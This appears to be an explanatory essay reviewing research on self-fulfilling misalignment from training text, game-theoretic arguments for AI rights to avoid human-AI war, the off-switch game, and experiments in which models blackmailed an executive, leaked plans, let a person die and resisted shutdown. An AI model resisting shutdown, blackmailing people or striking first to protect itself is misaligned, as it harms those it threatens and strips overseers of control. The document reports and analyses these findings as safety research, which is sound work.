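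*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) offers a limited test of a similar idea. The researchers had a user repeatedly reject a model's work, and used small detectors to measure internal activity associated with frustration and desperation. Rejection raised the two measures by 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. They then trained versions of the model to respond more calmly and gave them the same conversations. Both measures fell, and so did misbehaviour, by about 16 percentage points in one version. However, most of the improvement was not specific to rejection. The calmer models may simply have been better behaved in general, so the experiment doesn't establish that frustration caused the misconduct, let alone that resentment did.

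### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the theory explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own, so developers need only make the Assistant's character good. At the other, the model is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. Giving the Assistant a good character would then guarantee very little, because the model could take the mask off.

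On some of the views in between, the model might be continuing a plot as well as playing a character. Many stories begin with a helpful machine that later goes wrong, and a model could steer towards that ending even though the Assistant, as a character, has no plan to betray anyone. Examining the Assistant's intentions would not reveal the problem, because it would lie in the expected plot.

One experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the operating-system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin, with heads leading to an easy probability problem and tails to planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, so on that view it should have had no reason to favour either result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such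 pairs of tasks, the finished model favoured the outcome that Claude prefers, while the base model it came from typically gave each side about an even chance. Post-training had changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant, although the Assistant's preferences may simply have affected the other text it produces.

The theory may also become less accurate as companies do more post-training, which could teach models new ways to pursue goals that don't come from any character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this happening during 2025. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which compares models with people in psychological experiments, suggests some movement in that direction. Newer base models match human behaviour better than older ones, but post-training makes models match it less well, and the gap is wider in newer generations. However, an assistant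 that avoids common human reasoning mistakes can still be just as much a character, even though it is less like the average person.

### Raising models on good and bad examples

A proper test of self-fulfilling misalignment has to change a model's training text from the start, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far smaller than the leading assistants. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on text from which the researchers had removed nearly all writing about AI. The others trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a temptation and either give in or behave well.

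The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad option usually offers something that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether what the model learned would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

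The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column covers the first set of scenarios after identical post-training, with no description of the assistant's character in the prompt.

| What the model read | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-back scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Nearly all AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
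| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The good examples had by far the clearest effect, which carried over to the held-back scenarios and persisted after post-training. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% brought the model roughly to that rate (although a model that firmly made the bad choice in some scenarios and the good choice in others could also average near half). On the held-back scenarios there was no rise. After post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to identify and correct in later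 training, but they say they lack a clear explanation.

Bad examples did make the model worse when the researchers added them only in the last 9% of base training. The share of bad choices rose well above half, even on the held-back scenarios, and stayed above the ordinary model's after post-training. This happened even though the model was trained on only about a tenth as many invented documents as the one that got them throughout. In practice, stories about HAL and Skynet are scattered throughout pretraining, which is closer to the condition in which the harm disappeared.

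Removing AI text from the pretraining data lowered the share of bad choices from 45% to 31%, which shows that writing about AI in general makes a difference. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from fiction, or even from negative writing, because the filter was very broad. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, Skynet or large language models, and many more in which a word like "robot" appeared with a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common triggers.

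Only some of the good examples were science fiction. Others imitated research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of purely fictional stories, one of which rewrote classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that most of a story is plot and scenery. Another is that the targeted documents described situations very like the ones in the test, which would make the main result less impressive.

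The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. They trained each model only once, and they tested the models only on short multiple-choice questions because models this small can't do much as agents. Training on text about well-behaved AIs also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. When the researchers trained the models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became misaligned, including the one trained on good examples.

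### Does the lesson last?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of this work in March 2026 on a much more capable model, similar to o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, partly by reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it would not mask any effect of the documents.

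On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies finished in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. This order did not hold in more realistic tests. In most of the conversation tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations, the bad-AI copy did better than the good-AI copy. The good-AI copy did better in a blackmail test. In tasks where the models worked as agents, there was no significant difference on average.

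OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about AI misconduct of any kind make the subject more prominent to a model, which lets later training teach it good behaviour more efficiently. If so, the topic of a story could matter more than how its AI behaves. But the model in this experiment read fairly few documents, and only late in its training, so bad examples throughout training might have a stronger effect.

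The lesson can fade when later training contradicts it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. In later cases where the charter's choice was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it about as much as before.

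The effect also worked in reverse. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, and 164 examples that favoured the charter cut this to 46%. So a few demonstrations can outweigh a great deal of text, whether that text is good or bad. This makes stories like Skynet less worrying, but the training environments described earlier, in which a model earned reward by cheating, remain a concern because good stories are unlikely to offset a bad reward.

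Text seen early in training might shape a model more deeply, though. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In each comment, the Assistant judges the text so far by a written set of values. Models trained on these comments from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while models trained on them only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one trained on more text.

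This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents had the larger effect on base models. But the comments show the Assistant applying its values, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents describe what other AIs did. The comments also worked best when post-training used the same style, and even the larger model had only 3 billion parameters. It isn't yet clear when in training a model is easiest to influence.

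### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

The best-known claim about stories and AI behaviour concerns a test in which Claude Opus 4, facing replacement in an invented company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They considered three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude behave well was accidentally encouraging this behaviour.
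- Training for other purposes, such as ability, was having a bad side effect.
- The safety training had gaps, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third hypothesis explained most of the misconduct. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test had it act as an agent that could read and send email. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story typically would. Further reinforcement learning did not make the misconduct worse in their experiments, which counts against the first two hypotheses.

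They also changed the AI's name in a related scenario that gave it the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The persona theory would predict this if safety training had improved the Claude character but left the model's general idea of an AI unchanged. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and this result doesn't show where its general idea of an AI came from.

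To test the role of pretraining more directly, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, even though they were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set, which combined positive stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories that showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries improved the results further, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

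Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, likely for at least two reasons. Anthropic's documents explained Claude's own values and character, while OpenAI's were more generic. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless, while OpenAI trained only for ability.

None of this shows that bad stories caused the blackmail. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and here quite different remedies worked. Training on scenarios very similar to the tests, with carefully reasoned answers, reduced average misconduct from 22% to about 1%. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and they weren't stories about AI. If a successful remedy revealed the cause, this result would suggest that the blackmail came from a shortage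 of good advice. The blackmail could also have come from material about humans, since fiction and news often feature people who use a secret to save their jobs.

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included fiction about evil AI. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run one. Tice and colleagues came closest, but their filter removed nearly everything about AI, and their models were too small for a test like this.

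The claim became stronger as it spread. The study says that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and that those expectations affected its behaviour mainly because of the gap in safety training. In a post on X, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which covers far more than fiction. According to Futurism's *Blame Game*, Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The headlines were simpler, as in Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), published by Euronews, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do".

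The Next Web also suggested that such behaviour is less mysterious than it would be if the model had genuine goals, because the model is only continuing a familiar pattern. That may be true, but a model that imitates a blackmailer and has access to real email can still threaten real people. Its behaviour can be hostile regardless of where the model learned it. It is also a design failure, since the developers chose the training text and left the gap in the safety training.

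### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

If stories can make AI behave worse, so might the literature on AI safety, which describes in detail how an AI could deceive its developers and why it would want to. Claude's paperclips came from that literature, not Hollywood. Tice and colleagues drew most of their scenarios from safety blogs, essays and interviews, so their bad examples resemble safety researchers' worries more than a *Terminator* film.

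Stories about evil AI probably do little harm to today's assistants. Bad examples spread throughout training did no lasting damage in Tice and colleagues' main experiment, and in OpenAI's tests they sometimes seemed to help. When bad text does affect behaviour, good text affects it more. Good text also relies on some of the same material, because it often shows an AI that considers the harmful option, understands its appeal and rejects it. A model that had never read about deception or power-seeking might be unable to identify what to avoid.

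The case for concern is stronger for future models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's point that the problem may become much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Today's assistants can draw on many accounts of chatbots helping people with tasks such as homework. Most writing about superintelligence is about catastrophe, so a model that considered itself superintelligent would have far fewer good examples to follow. No experiment so far has tested this, because the models involved had no reason to see themselves that way.

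Even so, silence would do harm, because researchers need to publish failures so that others can check and fix them, and the public needs to know about the risks. Companies that train models have less harmful options because they choose the training text. They can add well-made examples of how a very capable AI should behave, and leave out the few kinds of document that would help a misbehaving model, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning. People could still read those documents.

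## Could trying to destroy an AI start the conflict?

People might cause a conflict with AI by trying to prevent one. If a system can foresee that a company plans to delete it for having the wrong goals, the system has a reason to act first. People who expect that have a reason to delete it sooner. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have mostly worried about machines that carry out their objectives in unexpected ways, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

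In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators set off a war by panicking. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people and AI could end up fighting even if both sides were calm and rational and would be better off at peace. They draw on a theory that political scientists developed to explain wars between states.

### Why would two rational sides fight?

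Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. To explain a war, we therefore have to show what stops the two sides from agreeing on such a split, not just that they want the same things or that nobody can force them to keep the peace. Fearon finds two good answers.

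One is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and determination that the other side doesn't, and exaggerating could get them a better deal. If each side in the example believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side knows the other could be bluffing.

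The other answer is that one side may have a reason to break the deal later, especially if it is getting stronger. Suppose that 100 is at stake this year and another 100 next year, and that a war this year would settle both years and destroy a fifth of the total. People have a 90% chance of beating an AI now but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to them. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year and 28 next year, because by then the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a war and wouldn't settle for less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 128, which is less than 144, so they attack now.

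A peaceful split of 150 for people and 50 for the AI would have been better for both than a war this year, from which the AI can expect only 16. The AI could promise people that split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year. Fearon therefore blames preventive wars on the lack of believable promises rather than on the growth in power itself.

Some disputes also seem to be over things that can't be divided. Fearon doubts that this often explains wars, because one side can usually offer something else in compensation, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems too. For example, people could offer a compromise over whether an AI keeps running, which seems all-or-nothing, by switching it off, keeping a copy and promising to run it again later. The difficulty would then be whether the AI could rely on that promise.

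In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually bad between people and AIs of roughly human ability. Rival states can often study each other's armies and earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI or knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Some people also assume that AIs could only ever be tools, so they would put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate about.

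AI systems also keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, which makes the problem of shifting power worse. Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power too. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker and less able to hold people to the bargain. If people instead agreed to let it improve itself, they would then have to trust it to keep its promises.

Goldstein adds that a war with AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies often keep to limits that both sides recognise, such as not crossing a coastline or not using poison gas, partly because each has something similar to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He also proposes better ways to measure what AI systems can do, which would be useful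 even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

### Attack or hold back

In a small game that shows the incentives, people and an AI each choose whether to attack or hold back. The numbers, which are only illustrative, show how well each side does.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3 each | People 1, AI 4 |
| People attack | People 4, AI 1 | 2 each |

A side that attacks gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other attacks. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

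Salib and Goldstein think current law gives people and a capable, misaligned AI reasons to attack each other. They count deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AI as an attack, since each would stop it from pursuing its goals. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, and a company that owns an AI sharing, say, 40% of the company's goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. An AI that harmed only the company's chief executive would face reprisals from everyone else, so it has a reason to disempower people in general. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk that it will retaliate.

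In this first game, each side would attack even if it were certain that the other would hold back, because 4 is more than 3, so fear isn't what drives the conflict. Fear becomes decisive only when peace is worth more than a successful attack. Suppose trade between people and the AI raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 for each side and leaves the other values unchanged. Peace is now stable, because a side that expects restraint does best to hold back, since 5 is more than 4. War is stable too, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack, since 2 is more than 1.

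Which outcome they get depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the AI thinks there is a probability p that people will hold back, then holding back is worth 5p + 1(1 − p) to it and attacking is worth 4p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is more than one half. A credible report that people were about to delete every misaligned system could push p below that level and start a war that neither side wanted, even if the report was false. Larger gains from trade would make peace more stable. If mutual restraint were worth 7 to each side, the AI would hold back as long as it thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that people would too.

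### How legal rights are supposed to help

Salib and Goldstein propose to create those gains by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. The argument requires only that AIs respond to incentives, whether or not they are conscious or deserve anything.

A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small deals, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, which it could use however it liked. Both would gain and could then make another deal. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game, a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

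That calculation gives a trade far in the future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and reply that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. An AI that expected people to turn on it soon would have good reason to discount later trades like this. Peace also requires that nobody knows which trade will be the last, because at that point neither side has any future trade to lose by attacking. A company that announced when it would delete a system would let the system work out which trade was the last.

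Banning people from deleting AIs would be a less reliable way to prevent conflict than trading with them. Under a ban, people could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to leave it with something. In the original game, when people attack and the AI doesn't resist, there are 5 points in total to share. The AI would need more than 2 of them to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would need more than 3 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which adds up to more than 5. With other payoffs the ban could just about work, as it does in Salib and Goldstein's main example. But people would still gain by repealing it, so the AI would have reason to doubt that it would last. Trade is more credible because people would lose something by ending it.

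Rights would also give the law a way to punish AIs. A fine can't deter a system that owns nothing and expects its owner to delete it anyway. Once an AI has property and contracts to lose, the law could require it to disclose how it uses its computing power and forbid it from upgrading itself without supervision. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

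They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about people, but the groups involved have roughly equal ability and can't copy themselves or do without human workers.

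### Where the plan could fail

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their whole analysis assumes an AI whose goals conflict with people's, and they rely on known training failures and instrumental convergence to make that assumption plausible. The self-defence account is therefore less of a rival to the hostile-AI account than it first appears, since an AI without goals would have nothing to defend. The strategic argument adds a reason why a clash of goals might turn violent even when compromise was possible, and something people could do about it besides getting the goals right.

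Trade also requires an AI that wants something others can offer it. The o3 model that broke its promises to get a better score showed no interest in having its own money or computing time. A contract would have little effect on such a system unless keeping it raised the system's score.

An AI doesn't have to care about its own survival. Instrumental convergence gives many AIs a reason to avoid deletion, but one that wants a disease cured might accept being replaced by a better researcher. The threat of deletion would give such an AI no reason to strike first.

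Another difficulty is that the AI may become much stronger. If its gains from attacking people who hold back rise from 4 to 6 in the game with trade, while mutual restraint still gives it 5, attacking is once again its best choice whatever people do. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could stay valuable to an AI long after it surpassed people at every task. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to look after its computers.

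Whether an AI would do better to trade with people than to fight them depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it can hire people, who don't run on chips, and pay them in things it has plenty of. If it is short of energy, people are competitors, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do best to take the power supply and let people starve. The two cases are harder to separate than their example suggests, because making and running more chips also takes energy and land.

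The example also doesn't show that the AI would rather pay for what people had to sell than take it by force. To make force less attractive, Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. They think that if an AI were so strong that it neither feared retaliation nor needed workers, people would die whether or not it had rights.

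Rights could even help an AI become that strong, because it could spend its earnings on computers, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights can't make conflict more likely in their model, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway. At worst, rights would delay the fight until the AI was harder to beat, and legal limits on self-improvement are meant to prevent that.

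This answer relies heavily on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If people could keep the AI under control, or if it had little to gain from attacking, then giving it wealth and legal standing could create a new danger. The limits on self-improvement also bring back the problem of trust, because an AI that obeyed them would be giving up future power in exchange for rights that people could later take away.

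Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late. While AIs are weak, people could exploit them, so choosing to trade with them instead would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of good faith. If granting rights early turned out to be a mistake, they expect that some frightening event, such as a failed takeover, would unite people behind withdrawing the rights, but this is reassuring only if the first serious takeover attempt fails.

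### What kind of AI would accept an off switch?

Legal rights are a way of living with an AI that wants something people don't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an AI that would have no reason to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, who described the coffee-fetching robot, was a co-author. In their game, a robot considering an action can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait, which gives the human the chance to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is.

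Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action would be worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it would do 10 worth of harm. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows which case is the real one will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best to leave the off switch in the human's hands, because the human's decision tells it something it wants to know. Writing U for the value of the action to the human and E for the average over what the robot believes, the general result is

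E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or harmful.

But if the human chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead only if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would expect 9 from going ahead and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it would wait only for a human who was wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is more likely than the robot to be right.

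The off-switch game protects people only if the AI cares about what they want, is unsure what that is, and believes that the person at the switch knows better. The last two conditions could weaken as AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky has objected that an AI which had learned everything it could from people would have no further reason to defer to them, even if it had misunderstood what they wanted. Ordinary training can't yet guarantee the first condition. An AI that wants paperclips learns nothing relevant to its goal when someone reaches for the switch, and will treat that person as an obstacle. The game then gives no protection, and people again face the strategic problem that Salib and Goldstein describe.

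### What have developers promised retired models?

Developers have done much less than Salib and Goldstein propose. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences expressed about future models, but it didn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses about its retirement were mostly neutral. They included requests that Anthropic make the interviews standard and give more support to users attached to a particular model.

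Anthropic's first reason was safety. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the company wanted to give models less reason to see retirement as a threat. It also mentioned users who miss old models, researchers who may still want to study them, and the possibility that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It still retires models because each additional model it offers to the public adds to its costs.

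Storing a model's weights costs little, which makes the promise to keep them easier to believe than an expensive one. Keeping them also makes retirement reversible. But it would do little for the kind of AI in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a stored model can't pursue its goals unless someone runs it again. Anthropic has said it is also exploring ways to give past models some means of pursuing their interests, which is closer to what Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

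The promise might have more effect on a model that resists replacement because it is playing a character who is afraid of dying. The training text of later models will probably mention the promise, giving them at least one example of a developer that didn't destroy the AI it replaced.

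## How do models behave when told they will be shut down?

Salib and Goldstein's theory predicts that a capable AI with goals of its own will resist when people try to shut it down. Researchers have tested current models for this in invented scenarios where shutdown is imminent. In some of these tests, models resisted nearly every time. But most of the tests also gave the model a task that shutdown would interrupt, so it is harder to tell whether the models were defending themselves or trying to finish the task.

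### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The best-known of these experiments, Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", covered 16 models from several companies, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model handled email for Summit Bridge, an invented company, and had an assigned goal such as serving American interests. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

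*Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports that in one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson's wife instead of blackmailing him, and falsely claimed that company policy required the message.

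In a more extreme version, models were able to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Fortune (2025) reports that most were willing to do so when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, although Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". A few months later, Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model, that it had never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world.

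### Was it the threat or the goal?

To find out what caused the misconduct, the researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict, according to La Salle Falconer's *We Taught AI to Win at All Costs* (2025). Either one alone was enough to produce misconduct.

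The version with a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals is the best test of self-defence. According to the emails in this version, the replacement had exactly the same priorities and performed better. An AI whose only goal was its task should have let this happen, yet most of the models still blackmailed the executive, though less often than before.

The models wrote down several different reasons, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted in the discussion under Google DeepMind's paper on shutdown. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system really shared their priorities, which they had no way to check, much as Fearon's rival states have trouble trusting each other's promises. Some simply wrote statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". The researchers could not tell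 whether the cause was a wish to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up, and thought it was probably a combination.

Models also misbehaved without a threat to their existence. In another scenario, they could send secret plans to a competitor that seemed friendlier to their assigned goal. Every model leaked the plans even when nobody planned to replace it, The Decoder reports. The researchers tried eight goals, including ensuring that ethical principles guided the company's decisions, and all eight led to misconduct.

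A threat alone was enough to produce blackmail and a conflict alone was enough to produce leaks, but blackmail was more common when both were present. In the main version, the models' explanations often cited the assigned goal. In a typical example that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model's stated reason for preventing its shutdown is that it could no longer serve American interests afterwards. Instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning. No model blackmailed anyone in the control condition, where it had no reason to, which counts against malice.

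Claude also blackmailed more often when it judged the situation real (55.1% of the time) than when it judged it a test (6.5%), according to gentic.news. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models blackmailed only because they were playing along with an obvious game. Both figures are far below Opus 4's 96%, so they must come from a different version of the scenario.

However, the researchers didn't control which runs Claude judged to be real, so something else about a run could have led it both to suspect a test and to behave well. For instance, if Claude happened to think harder about ethics in some runs, it might have noticed both that blackmail was wrong and that the story was suspiciously neat.

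### Switching off in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran a simpler test in 2025 that gave the models nobody to threaten. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

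The resistance is less surprising given that the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to accept an interruption. When a user's message told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. That fell to 67% when a clearer message told it to accept shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task, and to 2% when a message said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

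Google DeepMind's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that led to shutdown. Trying to hand in its answers early or looking around first counted as a failure. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week course project, later repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 100 runs of each version. The table gives the share of runs in which each model resisted or, for Gemini, failed to comply at once.

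| Model | Tester | No instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Palisade | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| GPT-5 | Palisade | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Grok 4 | Palisade | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| o4-mini | BlueDot | – | 15% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's clearest instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting shutdown, over 500 runs each. All three models still complied every time when told that the company would wipe them and install a newer model. They also complied every time when the researchers went back to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. This matches LeCun's point that a coffee-fetching robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee.

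Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning cited a need to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of these runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed to comply less often when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, but its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of those failures. One of the researchers compared its position to that of an escape-room player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the game.

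The results depend heavily on the exact wording, though. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found them less effective than the instructions it had written itself. A finding of zero resistance is also less reliable when it comes from fewer runs. If a model resisted 3% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no resistance in BlueDot's 100 runs. Zero resistance in 1,000 runs rules out rates above about 0.3% with about the same confidence.

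### Does a clearer instruction settle it?

The two groups of researchers agree more than the headlines suggested. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. Google DeepMind does not rule out that the models mildly prefer to stay on, but argues that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference. It also argues that the results point to a risk of accidents from unclear instructions rather than to an AI with its own agenda.

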